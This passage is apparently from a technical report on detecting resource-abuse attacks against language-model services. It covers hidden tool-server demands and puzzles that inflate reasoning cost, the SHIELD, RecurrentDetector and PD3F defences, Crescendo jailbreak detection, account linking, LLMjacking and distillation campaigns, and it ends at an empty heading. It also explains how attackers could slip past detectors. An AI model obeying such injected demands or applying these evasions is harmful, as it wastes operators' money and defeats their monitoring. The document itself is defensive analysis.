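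During abuse, the visible conversation may be identical to an ordinary one while the hidden part differs. The total variation distance between abusive and ordinary use may then be zero for a detector that receives only the conversation, but large for one that also receives documents and tool messages. A web page about Mars would not normally tell a chatbot to solve an unrelated puzzle first, and a stock database doesn't need pages of filler. Kumar and colleagues concede that a defence designed to look for such puzzles could find theirs, because they don't fit the surrounding text.

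A careful attacker can narrow that distance. Clawdrain presented its demands as a check that the news data was fresh, and real services do sometimes require several verification steps. Gemini accepted the explanation and once called the system "fascinatingly complex". But the operator can remove the tool or go back to an earlier version without any honest user losing access, a remedy it lacks against a dishonest customer.

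These experiments strengthen the case against relying on text filters by showing that a short conversation with a correct answer can cost hundreds of times more than it appears to, and that a content filter may miss this even when it receives every hidden step. But they don't show that a customer could do the same to the appliance shop, because the 658-fold increase required control of the tool server.

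A customer could, however, ask a question that needs many lookups, such as which of the shop's branches have each of its washing machines in stock. Inspecting the tool's messages would then reveal nothing wrong, because its replies would be legitimate and every call necessary. None of these four experiments measured how many resources such a question could use.

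## Detecting excessive cost within one conversation

A detector for resource abuse has to check whether a request will use more resources than it should. This is different from checking whether the text is prohibited, and NHI Mgmt Group, a security research and training organisation, recommends running the two checks separately.

An operator can measure or predict what a request costs, but has to judge what it should cost, because that depends on what the user needs. For example, a teacher might reasonably ask a chatbot for 20 fraction problems with worked solutions. At 200 tokens each, they would cost 6 cents at an illustrative price of $15 per million output tokens, about 13 times as much as a 300-token reply.

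An operator can check for excessive cost before the model answers, while it is writing, or after several turns. An early check can save more money but is based on less evidence.

### Recognising known attacks

SHIELD, the detector that scored 100 on fluent attack requests, checks each message before the main model receives it. Sivaroopan and colleagues built it in three stages:

1. The software converts the message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compares it with a database of known attacks. The database starts with 15 examples of each type. SHIELD blocks the message if the similarity exceeds 0.6.
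2. The software searches the message for exact fragments of the most similar stored attacks. This can catch a known fragment hidden in a long, harmless text.
3. A language model, gpt-oss-20b, judges the message using written instructions and the similar attacks from the first stage.

If an attack gets through and produces an abnormally long reply, SHIELD tests parts of the message on a separate copy of the model and adds the part that caused the long reply to the database. For a new type of attack, it also has a language model write new versions of the third stage's instructions and keeps the version that scores best. On one type of attack, this raised the F1 score by about 30 points.

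| F1 score by attack | Perplexity filter | General harm filter | SHIELD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDoS (fluent requests) | 36.5 | 87.6 | 100.0 |
| GCG-DoS (gibberish) | 96.1 | 96.9 | 99.9 |
| EOGen (gibberish mixed with ordinary text) | 95.8 | 81.3 | 95.3 |
| RL-GOAL (gibberish) | 99.2 | 93.7 | 99.6 |

SHIELD did best on three of the four attacks, but the much simpler perplexity filter did slightly better on EOGen. SHIELD's F1 score of 100 on AutoDoS means it caught every attack request in the test and flagged no honest ones. Its EOGen score is harder to interpret, because F1 doesn't separate missed attacks from false alarms. If SHIELD flagged no honest messages in that test, it caught about 91% of the attacks.

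Sivaroopan and colleagues set the 0.6 threshold high enough that the first stage flagged no honest messages in a small validation set of 100 prompts. Even if all 100 prompts had been honest, a filter that wrongly flags 3% of honest messages would flag none of them about one time in 20. With a 3% error rate, the appliance shop would wrongly block about 300 of its 9,900 honest conversations a day.

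A more basic problem is that the instructions SHIELD's optimiser produced for AutoDoS also match honest requests. They label a request malicious if it asks for a substantial number of responses, for example "7 or more", and emphasises detailed explanations or examples. The teacher's request for 20 worked problems fits that description, and so does a customer's request for a detailed comparison of eight washing machines. The rule did well in the test partly because the honest messages were benchmark questions, which seldom ask for that many items.

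SHIELD's third stage can sometimes correct this kind of mistake. In one example, a filter with a similar rule flagged a legitimate maths problem because it asked for a "detailed solution", but SHIELD passed the problem after comparing it with known attacks. The teacher's request, however, looks more like an AutoDoS request than a maths problem with one answer does. SHIELD's ability to learn could make matters worse, because it treats an abnormally long reply as evidence of an attack. A legitimate request for a long document could end up in the database and cause SHIELD to block similar requests from other people.

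A database of past attacks works best against an attacker who repeats them. Liu and colleagues found that one version of ReasoningBomb wrote very similar puzzles of up to 128 tokens, with similarity scores from 0.69 to 1.00. They suggest keeping a database of prompts that have caused long reasoning, along with the model's stored processing of those prompts. The database could help an operator recognise repeats, but the stored processing would save little, since reading a 128-token puzzle takes very little computation compared with writing 19,000 reasoning tokens. Liu and colleagues argue that optimised attacks need consistent patterns to work reliably, but someone who simply asks for a large amount of ordinary material does not need them.

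### Predicting the length of the reply

Instead of trying to recognise an attack, a detector could predict how long the reply will be. Some existing products measure only the length of the message. Cloudflare, which provides security services for websites, lets operators limit how often a visitor can send prompts of more than, say, 2,000 tokens, but a one-line request for 1,000 exercises would pass because the count doesn't estimate the length of the reply.

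In *The Cost of Being Wordy* (2025), the security company Protect AI tried to predict the length of a reply from its prompt. According to NHI Mgmt Group, Protect AI's classifier sorts prompts into broad groups, from "mid" to "ultra-long", because exact lengths are hard to predict and an operator doesn't need them to decide which requests to slow down or reject.

Exact prediction is difficult partly because the same prompt can produce replies of very different lengths. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Length Prediction*, had two small open models answer each prompt 16 times. For six representative prompts, the longest reply was two to four times the median length. The researchers then trained a small network to predict the median from the numbers the model computes while reading the prompt, which adds little cost because the model has to compute them anyway. These are the average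 errors for Qwen-2.5-7B:

| Average error, in tokens | School maths | Coding | Long documents | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the same length | 60 | 56 | 146 | 265 |
| Best predictor | 30 | 32 | 51 | 114 |
| Variation between replies to the same prompt | 33 | 25 | 57 | 56 |

On maths and long documents, the predictor's error was slightly smaller than the natural variation between replies. Chat was the hardest to predict, with an error about twice the natural variation.

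An average error of 114 tokens costs less than a fifth of a cent, so it would hardly matter to an operator separating 300-token replies from 10,000-token ones. But the average may not hold for very long replies. Guessing the same length for every chat prompt was wrong by only 265 tokens on average, so replies of many thousands of tokens must have been rare in the test.

Results also vary between tests. *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations* (2026) reported that its method, which also uses the model's internal activity, was more accurate than earlier ones. When Wang and colleagues tried that method on Qwen's chat replies, its average error was 276 tokens, worse than always guessing the same length. They suggest their version relied too heavily on the first few tokens of the prompt.

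Very long replies are more common than one might expect. If every token had the same small probability p of ending the reply, the probability of a reply longer than n tokens would be:

P(length > n) = (1 − p)ⁿ

With an average length of 300 tokens, only about one reply in 22,000 would exceed 3,000. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026), which used 100 replies to each of 1,000 prompts, found that real lengths have a much heavier tail, meaning that very long replies are more frequent. Its explanation is that the probability of ending varies from one reply to another and is sometimes close to zero. If the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(α−1), averaging over p gives:

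P(length > n) ≈ constant × n^(−α)

With α = 2, for example, replies over 30,000 tokens would be a hundredth as common as replies over 3,000, rather than practically nonexistent. An honest user can therefore receive a very long reply by chance.

A heavy tail also affects what the operator should predict. If a prompt produces 300 tokens 15 times and 5,000 tokens once, the median is 300 tokens, but the average, which determines the bill, is 594. Wang and colleagues trained one version of their predictor to estimate the whole range of likely lengths, which is more useful here because an operator could estimate the chance that a reply will exceed 5,000 tokens. But even a perfect forecast wouldn't distinguish the teacher from an attacker who requested the same 20 problems for no reason.

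### Stopping a loop while the model writes

Once the model starts writing, a detector can look for signs that the reply has stopped being useful. *Breaking the Loop* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RecurrentDetector, which is designed to stop models that repeat nearly the same text until they reach a length limit. It examines the model's internal activity, so it can catch loops in which a name or number changes each time.

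The software records which of the model's artificial neurons are active for each token, then finds the other token in the reply with the most similar pattern. On average, about 85% of the pattern matched in ordinary replies, compared with more than 95% in replies stuck in a loop. The check starts after about 400 tokens, and 78% of replies in a public collection of conversations are no longer than that. A small classifier uses the similarity scores to decide whether to stop the reply.

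Yu and colleagues used 3,400 prompts to train and test the detector on six open models. Of these prompts, 1,000 were honest ones from the public collection and 2,400 were machine-made. Half of the machine-made prompts caused loops.

| Model | Loops caught | Other replies wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 100% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 98.6% | 1.6% |
| Vicuna 13B | 97.1% | 3.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91.6% | 5.2% |
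| Llama 2 7B | 60.0% | 2.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The detector's accuracy averaged 95.2%, but it missed half the loops on one model and none on another. Stopping a loop at 400 tokens saves 80% of the output allowed by the test's 2,000-token limit, and more than 99% on a model that can write 128,000 tokens.

The test provides little evidence about long honest replies. More than 99.7% of the replies in the public collection were shorter than 2,000 tokens, so a sample of 1,000 would contain about three longer ones. The detector might also mistake an honest reply that is repetitive by design for a loop, such as a table that lists the same ten features for 30 washing machines.

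### Giving expensive users less priority

PD3F, a defence that Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PD3F*, designed for operators who run their own models, doesn't depend on finding a loop. After each reply, it measures the running time, the peak use of the graphics processor and its memory, and the lengths of the message and reply. It then computes two scores. The first measures how much the reply consumed:

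consumption = size of (time, processor use, reply length) for this request / size of the same three for an average honest request

"Size" here means the square root of the sum of the squares. The second score measures how closely the overall pattern of resource use resembles that of honest requests. PD3F considers a score normal if it falls within a range based on past honest requests. With Q1 and Q3 as the points below which a quarter and three quarters of honest scores fall, and λ as a setting chosen by the operator, the range is:

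Q1 − λ(Q3 − Q1) to Q3 + λ(Q3 − Q1)

The consumption score may depend mostly on reply length. Suppose an average honest reply takes 10 seconds, 90% of the processor and 300 tokens, while another reply takes 100 seconds, 95% and 4,000 tokens. If the software uses these raw numbers, the score is about 13, almost the same as the ratio of the two lengths.

Users whose requests look normal on both scores gain priority, and users whose requests look abnormal on both lose it. PD3F also gives each user a target length for the next reply:

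target = minimum + (current priority / starting priority) × (system limit − minimum)

PD3F's minimum target length for a reply is twice the average length of replies to honest users. With an average of 300 tokens and a system limit of 4,096, a user who has lost half their starting priority gets a target of 600 + 0.5 × 3,496 = 2,348 tokens. Once a reply passes its target, PD3F raises the probability of the token that ends it. New users start with full priority, so their target equals the system limit and PD3F doesn't shorten their first reply.

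The researchers tested PD3F on six open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Ten simulated honest users each sent five requests while other users attacked. On average, PD3F identified at least 98% of each of three kinds of attack. Under the AutoDoS attack, a server using PD3F completed up to about six times as many honest requests per second as one that handled requests in order of arrival. On Llama 3.1 8B under AutoDoS, removing PD3F's mechanism for shortening replies more than doubled the total processing time, and removing its priority system cut the rate of completed honest requests from 1.71 to 0.82 per second.

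PD3F can also slow a service that nobody is attacking. Llama 3.1 70B completed 40% fewer legitimate requests per second with PD3F than when it handled them in order of arrival. The other five models ranged from 5% slower to 24% faster.

PD3F produced some false positives in the paper's own tests, although the paper concludes that it identifies attacks without any. On Mistral 7B, between 5% and 7% of flags were wrong, depending on the attack. The paper calls this figure the "FPR", the usual abbreviation for false positive rate, but divides wrong flags by all flags instead of by all honest requests. The two rates can differ greatly, as they did for the shop's rule about 5,000-token replies.

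PD3F's honest requests came from the same five benchmarks as SHIELD's, so its test also included few honest users who wanted long answers. PD3F would probably disrupt the teacher's work less than SHIELD would, since it shortens or delays replies without refusing them. But a teacher who regularly asked for worked problems would lose priority, wait longer and eventually receive incomplete sets.

### Why long, useful-looking answers are harder

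The 2026 survey by Zhang and colleagues lists RecurrentDetector and PD3F among the defences against unbounded drift, in which a model loses track of its task or fails to stop. It found that most measures against overthinking, in which the answer stays relevant but grows far too long, were designed to save money in ordinary use rather than to counter attacks.

Loops are easier to target than long, relevant answers because their repetition can be detected, and because stopping a model that has written the same sentence 50 times does no harm. Cutting off a long, relevant answer could remove the part the user wanted.

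PD3F caught AutoDoS, whose replies look useful, by responding to high resource use. Even its measure of repetition rises for ordinary writing, because it counts how often the most frequent token appears after the reply passes its target length. A common word that makes up 5% of the text appears 50 times in 1,000 tokens. A loop of ten different tokens repeats each of them 100 times, so the measure rises only twice as fast for the loop.

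RecurrentDetector and PD3F also need access to the running model. A shop that rents a model from a provider can filter messages before sending them, but it usually can't examine the model's internal activity or change the probability that a reply will end.

### Cost that builds up over several turns

Each message and reply in a conversation may look normal even when the total cost is unusually high. A detector with access to the whole conversation can measure how fast the context is growing, how often the visitor asks for the same material, and how the total cost compares with what the task usually costs.

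That comparison has to account for the model rereading the earlier discussion on every turn, which makes long conversations cost more per turn. Suppose a customer furnishing a kitchen asks the shop's chatbot about six appliances and spends five turns on each. At the illustrative prices used for the 40-turn attack, without caching, six separate conversations would cost 70 cents, while the same 30 turns in one conversation would cost $1.83. A detector that used 70 cents as the baseline would flag a customer who was about to buy all six appliances.

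Repeated requests are better evidence of abuse, because a customer who has received a comparison rarely needs it again. But people also repeat a request when the first answer was wrong or missed the point.

The closest evidence on this kind of detection comes from jailbreaks. Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PsychoPass*, a working paper from the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore, tested whether the path of a conversation could predict if a jailbreak had succeeded. They generated 7,525 conversations using Crescendo, the gradual jailbreak technique. They converted each message into a list of numbers representing either its words or its meaning, and treated the sequence of lists as the conversation's path. Simple classifiers then made the prediction from the path's length, speed and shape.

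The classifiers achieved a near-perfect AUROC of 0.991, mostly by measuring the length of each conversation. AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen successful attack higher than a randomly chosen failed one, so guessing would give 0.5. Failed attacks always ran to the eight-turn limit, while successful ones ended after 3.3 turns on average. Removing the number of turns from the data made no difference, because the length of the path gave the classifiers much the same information.

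Ozmen and Majumdar then kept only the conversations that reached six turns and used just the first six turns of each. The AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. To estimate how much of the original result came from length, they assumed normally distributed scores and converted each AUROC into a measure of separation, d:

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

Here Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. The formula gives d = 3.35 for the full data and 0.74 for the equal-length conversations. If the contributions of length and shape are independent, their squares add up:

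share due to length = (3.35² − 0.74²) / 3.35² ≈ 95%

The remaining signal was weak but real, and some of it appeared early. With only the first two turns, the AUROC was still 0.61. Llama Guard 4 scored 0.49 on the first four turns, no better than guessing. However, the equal-length test left out about 88% of successful attacks because they had ended before the sixth turn.

The study compared successful jailbreaks with failed ones and included no honest conversations, so it doesn't measure how well such a method would detect resource abuse. Its lesson about testing still applies to resource abuse, though. If every attack in a test runs to 40 turns and every honest conversation stops at five, a complicated detector can get a perfect score just by counting turns, which the shop could do without the detector.

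In the jailbreak study, conversation length was largely a by-product of the rules for ending an attack. In resource abuse, length is often part of the damage, so a detector has good reason to use it. But a detector that costs more than a simple counter should catch something the counter misses. Ozmen and Majumdar recommend reporting results both with and without equal conversation lengths. For the shop, the equal-length results would show whether the detector could distinguish a 40-turn attack from an honest customer's 40-turn conversation.

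### What it costs to check

The check takes time and computing power. SHIELD's three stages take 97, 63 and 1,600 milliseconds. Sivaroopan and colleagues point out that catching an attack in the first two stages avoids the slow third one. But an honest message has to pass all three. If the stages run one after another, every honest customer waits almost 1.8 seconds longer. RecurrentDetector's classifier needs only 0.36 milliseconds per check, and PD3F's calculations take less than a hundredth of a second per round.

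Better design can reduce the cost of checking conversations, as it has for safety classifiers. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, described in 2025, check messages and replies for dangerous material such as help with chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that they added 23.7% to the computing cost. Judging each reply together with the message that prompted it cut successful jailbreaks by more than half in human testing, but added another 50% to the computing cost.

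Anthropic then split the checking between two classifiers. The first, called a probe, takes very little compute and uses numbers the main model has already computed. It checks every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to the second classifier, which takes more compute. Anthropic estimates that this system adds about 1% to the compute used for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. In a month of use on Claude Sonnet 4.5, it refused 0.05% of harmless requests.

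Whether the shop should check for resource abuse at all could depend on whether the check adds 23.7% or 1% to its bill. Suppose that each day 9,900 honest conversations cost 12 cents each and 100 attacks cost $3.04 each, for a total of about $1,492. A check that added 23.7% would cost $354, more than the $304 cost of all the attacks, so it would lose money even if it prevented every one. A check that added 1% would cost $15. If it caught 80 attacks and saved half the cost of each, it would save about $122, or $107 after paying for the check. But if it also interrupted 2% of the honest customers (198 people), the shop would lose money overall if each interruption cost it more than 54 cents in lost business.

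Anthropic's probe detects dangerous content, not heavy resource use. But Wang and colleagues' length predictor, like the probe, uses numbers that the main model has already computed, so a provider could build a similar two-stage system. The predictor would check every request, and a slower classifier would examine only those likely to produce very long replies. The teacher's request would still reach the slower classifier, which would therefore need training on honest requests like it.

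### What a useful test would need

Above all, a useful test needs honest users who want long answers. They might include teachers who need exercises, programmers who need whole files, translators with long documents and customers who are actually comparing 30 washing machines. For each kind of attack, the test should include honest requests whose replies are similar in length and require similar computation. The researchers could ask these users whether they used the replies, since an unread long reply is weak evidence of honest need.

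The test should also report the false positive rate separately for these users. An average over all honest traffic would hide the problem, because most people ask short questions. Researchers would need about 3,000 long honest conversations without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that a detector wrongly flags fewer than one in 1,000 such conversations. SHIELD's validation set, with 100 prompts in total, was too small to show this.

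A test of the detector should include attackers who know how it works and can adapt, for instance by asking for six detailed items when the rule flags seven. Attacks should also be as rare in the test traffic as they are in real use.

Tests of a detector need to use the same length limit as the operator. The 2026 survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* notes that when an attack runs to the limit, its amplification depends mostly on the ratio between that limit and the length of a normal reply. Stopping such an attack at 1,500 tokens avoids 63% of the output under a 4,096-token limit, but almost 99% under a 128,000-token limit. Researchers should therefore report how many tokens the model wrote before the detector stopped it, how many it would otherwise have written, and how much compute the check used.

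## Detecting abuse across sessions and accounts

A teacher and an attacker who each ask for 20 worked problems look identical in one conversation, but they may look different over several months. An attacker who wants to run up the operator's bill has to keep asking long after the teacher's class has enough exercises. An operator that knows which sessions come from the same person can add up differences too small to notice in any single session.

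### How small differences add up

The total variation distance limits what a detector can learn from one session. For many sessions, it is easier to start with a related measure called the Bhattacharyya coefficient, or overlap. For every possible transcript t, multiply the probability A(t) that an attack produces it by the probability H(t) that an honest session does, take the square root, and add up the results:

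overlap = Σ √(A(t) × H(t))

The overlap is 1 when attackers and honest users are equally likely to produce every transcript, and 0 when they never produce the same one. It sets a lower and an upper limit on the distance:

1 − overlap ≤ total variation distance ≤ √(1 − overlap²)

The lower limit follows from the error rates of the best possible detector. Its share of missed attacks plus its false positive rate equals 1 minus the distance. This total is also the sum, over all transcripts, of the smaller of A(t) and H(t). The smaller of two nonnegative numbers is never more than the square root of their product, so the total can't exceed the overlap. The upper limit follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

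If sessions are independent, the probability of a whole series is the product of the probabilities of its sessions. The overlaps therefore multiply too:

overlap of n sessions = overlapⁿ

Suppose the overlap for one session is 0.99, so attacks and honest sessions are very hard to tell apart.

| Sessions from one account | Overlap | Distance is at least | Distance is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
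| 10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| 300 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.999 |

With one session, any detector's detection rate is at most 14 percentage points above its false positive rate. With 300 sessions, the best detector has a gap of at least 95 points, so it catches at least 95% of attacking accounts and wrongly flags at most 5% of honest ones.

Such a detector keeps a running score for each account. After every session, it adds the natural logarithm of A(t)/H(t), which is positive for transcripts that are more common in attacks. In the earlier example of a careful attacker at the appliance shop, long comparisons made up 13% of the attacker's conversations and 10% of honest customers'. Each long comparison adds 0.26 to the score, each comparison of a few products adds 0.06, and each short enquiry subtracts 0.09. On average, the attacker's score rises by 0.0069 per conversation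 and an honest customer's falls by 0.0066. After 1,800 conversations, the attacker's score averages about 12 and an honest customer's about −12, while chance typically moves a score by about 5. For the careless attacker, whose long comparisons made up 40% of conversations, 27 conversations are enough to guarantee a distance of 0.95.

People have habits, so one user's sessions aren't independent samples of what honest users do in general. A teacher who asks for long worksheets this week will probably ask for more next week. Over 300 sessions, that teacher may look as unlike the average user as an attacker does, and a detector that treats these sessions as independent will wrongly raise its estimate of abuse with each one. The operator therefore needs to compare whole accounts with other whole accounts, including those of heavy users. Even then, the operator can't distinguish an attacker from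 honest users whose accounts look the same, however many sessions there are.

### Three hundred accounts instead of one

An attacker can avoid building up a record by opening 300 accounts and using each one once. If the operator judges each account separately, the distance is again at most 0.14, so with a false positive rate of 1%, the operator can catch at most 15% of the accounts.

Pooling everyone's sessions doesn't solve this. Suppose the shop's careful attacker is responsible for 300 of 10,000 conversations. The shop expects about 1,000 long comparisons, give or take 30 by chance, and the attacker adds nine, too few to stand out. The shop can detect the excess only once it knows which 300 conversations belong together.

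Linking accounts is therefore the central problem, though the operator can also make new accounts expensive. With a distance of 0.14, honest sessions averaging $0.05 and a cap of $3, the earlier bound limits the average cost of an attack session to about 47 cents, so 300 sessions cost the operator at most $142. If each account costs $1, an attacker who can reuse one account for all 300 sessions pays $1, while one who needs a new account for each session pays $300, more than the operator loses.

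The appliance shop has no such protection, because visitors can use its chatbot without an account. The shop can link conversations only by browser or network address.

### What links accounts and what it costs to hide

| Signal | How an attacker can avoid it | What avoidance costs |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per account | Spread the use over more accounts | More accounts to open and replace |
| Hours of activity | Keep human hours | Accounts sit idle for much of the day |
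| Timing across accounts | Stagger the requests | Less work per hour |
| Payment details | Use a different card for each account | Card fees and deposits |
| Shared devices and addresses | Disguise the device and connection | Proxy fees and constant care |
| Similar sequences of requests | Vary them and mix in unrelated ones | Effort, and tokens spent on cover |

Stripe, a payments company, has a commercial interest in these signals because it sells a fraud detector, Radar. Its *How to detect fake users and multiaccount sign-up abuse* recommends mapping accounts as a network, linked by shared email addresses, devices, phone numbers and billing addresses. A cluster of accounts that share several of these is probably the work of one person. Stripe acknowledges that attackers can fake a device fingerprint, the combination of settings that distinguishes one browser from another. But doing so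 consistently across many accounts takes effort that some attackers skip.

Many attackers seem to make little effort to disguise where their traffic comes from. Okta, which sells login software, found more than 105,000 automated sign-up attempts at an AI video company over about three years, all from 251 network addresses, an average of more than 400 attempts per address. More careful operations use residential proxies, which route traffic through household internet connections. Okta considers these addresses risky to block because they often have little or no history of malicious activity.

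Phone checks add to the cost of opening each account. WorkOS, another login company, calls a text-message check the most effective single measure against people who delete an account and open another, because they need a working number each time. Stripe warns that internet phone numbers can defeat simple checks and suggests asking the phone company whether the number is a real mobile line. Okta recommends passkeys, which are login credentials tied to a device, and says it hasn't seen a passkey used in any of the sign-up fraud it tracks. That may be partly because few services require one at sign-up, so attackers haven't yet needed them.

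Linking accounts also produces false positives, and their number grows quickly with the number of accounts. Ten thousand accounts make about 50 million pairs. If two unrelated accounts have a one in 100,000 chance of sharing a given feature, matching on that feature would produce about 500 false links. Requiring two such matches would cut the expected number to less than one if the features were independent. They often aren't. For example, people who share an office network may also have identical company laptops.

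### Free trials and resold access

Most of the evidence about abuse through many accounts comes from cases of people who want the model's answers without paying for them. The operator has to pay for this use and work out which accounts belong together, just as it would in a compliant attack.

Claire Vo runs ChatPRD, an AI product for product managers, alone. *How I fight token fraud as a solo founder* (Vo, 2026) reports that abuse led to losses of tens of thousands of dollars over a year and took up nearly all of Vo's engineering time. Among the six patterns Vo identified, people farmed free trials, resold promotional codes and built relays that passed other people's requests through ChatPRD. Someone also connected a custom tool that used the product for computing power 24 hours a day. Vo also found that people had been designing Roblox and Fortnite game maps at ChatPRD's expense.

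Different patterns of abuse require different signals. Constant use shows up in a single account's hours of activity, and game maps are obvious to anyone who reads the requests. Trial farming may be visible only across accounts, because each account stays within its allowance. Vo introduced business and technical controls, including a real-time fraud classifier, but eventually ended free trials. Honest newcomers lost their trial as a result, and a detector's false positive rate doesn't include that harm.

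Resale makes this kind of fraud worth organising. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) describes Chinese "account pools" that combine dozens or hundreds of accounts behind a single connection and switch accounts when a provider flags one. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, about $60. An account in such a pool may carry requests from many customers with different habits, so the provider can learn little about any one customer from the account's history.

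Lenhard also describes denial of wallet, in which people send floods of simultaneous requests to cost a provider money rather than to profit. These attacks can use the same accounts. Lenhard calls this an emerging form of abuse but gives no figures, so it is still unclear how common it is.

Stripe's estimates of multi-account abuse vary. Bakouch writes in *Expanding Stripe Radar to protect more of your business* that it accounts for more than one in six sign-ups at AI companies on Stripe's network. An interview transcript from the media company Every gives a figure of about 7%. The two figures may use different definitions. Stripe also reports that AI startups that offer free trials, open sign-up and direct access to their models see ten times as much attempted abuse as AI companies that sell to large businesses.

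The speed of abuse also makes it difficult to stop. Fortune (2026) reported that fraudsters use AI agents to burn through tokens in minutes, before a fraud manager could investigate. A detector that needs 300 sessions may get them within hours, but the operator will already have paid for them.

### Stolen accounts

A stolen account has a history, so the operator or the owner can compare its current use with its past use. The Hacker News (2026) describes a Reddit post by a Google Cloud customer who normally spent $180 a month. The customer claimed that a thief with a stolen access key had run up $82,314 in two days, more than 6,000 times the usual daily rate. A person or an automated system monitoring the bill could notice an increase that large without subtle statistics.

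*The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) describes how criminals now do this on a larger scale. It draws on Google's work on break-ins at financial, retail, technology and transport companies. According to the report, as quoted in Muncaster's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (2026), charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some incidents and reached a total of $1 million at some organisations before they revoked the thieves' access.

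The cases in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) show why the bill is such a useful signal of abuse. In one, thieves made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, or over 17 a second. In another, a reseller charged customers about $60 a month for unlimited use while passing nearly $1 million in costs to the victim. Several victims had never switched on language models in their cloud accounts, so even the first request was suspicious.

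One thief kept creating and deleting accounts inside the victim's cloud system, a way around rate limits according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*. None of the accounts lasted long enough to build up a record, but every charge went to the same company. The company's total spending would have exposed the thief without linking any accounts. Operators should therefore track totals for each paying customer as well as for each user.

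Working out who is behind the requests is harder for the model provider. According to TechRadar, the criminals pooled stolen credentials and used relays to hide where requests came from. A provider may notice a jump in one customer's spending but have no way to connect that customer with the next victim.

### Copying campaigns

The most detailed public description of linking comes from Anthropic and concerns distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on the replies of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Distillation has the opposite aim to resource abuse, because the copier wants the replies. But each request may still be harmless, and the evidence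 is in the pattern across accounts.

In June, Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reports that Anthropic put the total in a letter at 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which many honest programmers would exceed within a few hours of work. The average may hide large differences between accounts, but it shows how a provider that counts only the requests from each account can miss a very large campaign.

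Anthropic found DeepSeek's accounts by their identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It traced them to particular researchers through request metadata, the technical details that accompany a message. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of different types, which made the campaign harder to recognise as one operation. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. It would be odd for thousands of supposedly unrelated accounts to switch together, though a few honest users might switch that quickly.

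Anthropic also describes one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed requests meant to copy Anthropic's model with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it. The mixing makes the accounts' traffic look more ordinary, much as short enquiries help the careful attacker at the shop blend in.

These are Anthropic's accusations against its competitors, and the company doesn't say how many honest accounts its methods flagged or how many campaigns they missed. The accusations show that linking can work against a large operation that has to do a particular job. Someone who only wants to waste money can send any expensive request, so they don't need thousands of accounts asking for the same narrow kind of answer.

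### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a service has a million sessions, of which 1,000 are abusive. A detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate would raise 900 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones, so only 8% of its alarms would be correct. At two minutes per alarm, staff would need 363 hours to check them all.

| False positive rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
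|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 0.09% | 900 | 899 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 900 | 100 | 90% |

Suppose 1,000 of a million sessions are attacks and a detector catches 900 of them. For half its alarms to be correct, it can raise only 900 false alarms among the 999,000 honest sessions, a false positive rate of about 0.09%. Catching the other 100 attacks would barely help. With a 1% false positive rate, only about 9% of alarms would be correct even if the detector caught every attack.

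Stripe advertises 95% precision in blocking fraudulent free trials, meaning that 95% of the trials it blocks are fraudulent. The same hypothetical detector that had 8% precision would also reach 95% if one sign-up in six were abusive, and 87% if the share were 7%. Stripe's figure may therefore reflect how common trial abuse is as much as how good the detector is, and an operator with rarer abuse shouldn't expect to match it. Stripe also reports 42% fewer fraudulent trials at businesses that use Radar, which suggests that more than half still got through.

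Pooling sessions can lower the false positive rate, but it delays detection. With an overlap of 0.99 per session, about 690 sessions from one account are enough to guarantee that the best detector can keep false positives to 0.1% or less. Each session can cost the operator up to 47 cents, so the attacker could have cost the operator about $325 by then.

### Who gets flagged by mistake

Suppose 30 pupils sign up for a chatbot during the same lesson, using identical school laptops on one network, and all type in the question on the board. To the operator, this looks like one person with 30 accounts, because the devices, addresses, timing and requests all match. Stripe's guide suggests that an account with one weak link to others might face an extra check, while one with four strong links gets blocked. The pupils' accounts could easily have four strong links and be blocked by mistake.

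A detection system can wrongly link accounts used in the same school lesson if it counts their shared network and shared laptop model as separate pieces of evidence, because the lesson explains both matches. An operator could reduce this error by including schools, offices and libraries in the data from honest users that it uses to set the rules, or by counting the two matches as a single link.

A popular post can produce a similar pattern, because many people, honest or not, may follow its link at the same time. Runbear, a small AI company, describes how someone shared its trial offer in an online community as a way to farm free credits, and traffic then arrived in waves. Some users invented businesses to get past its checks. The company had a program that detected odd sign-ups, but it also had to avoid blocking real teams.

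Other honest users can also resemble attackers. Night-shift workers are active at unusual hours, families share computers, and some people pay by prepaid card because they have no bank account. Stripe advises operators to search for accounts connected to each confirmed abuser, which can expose the rest of an operation but can also implicate an innocent flatmate.

### Graded responses and appeals

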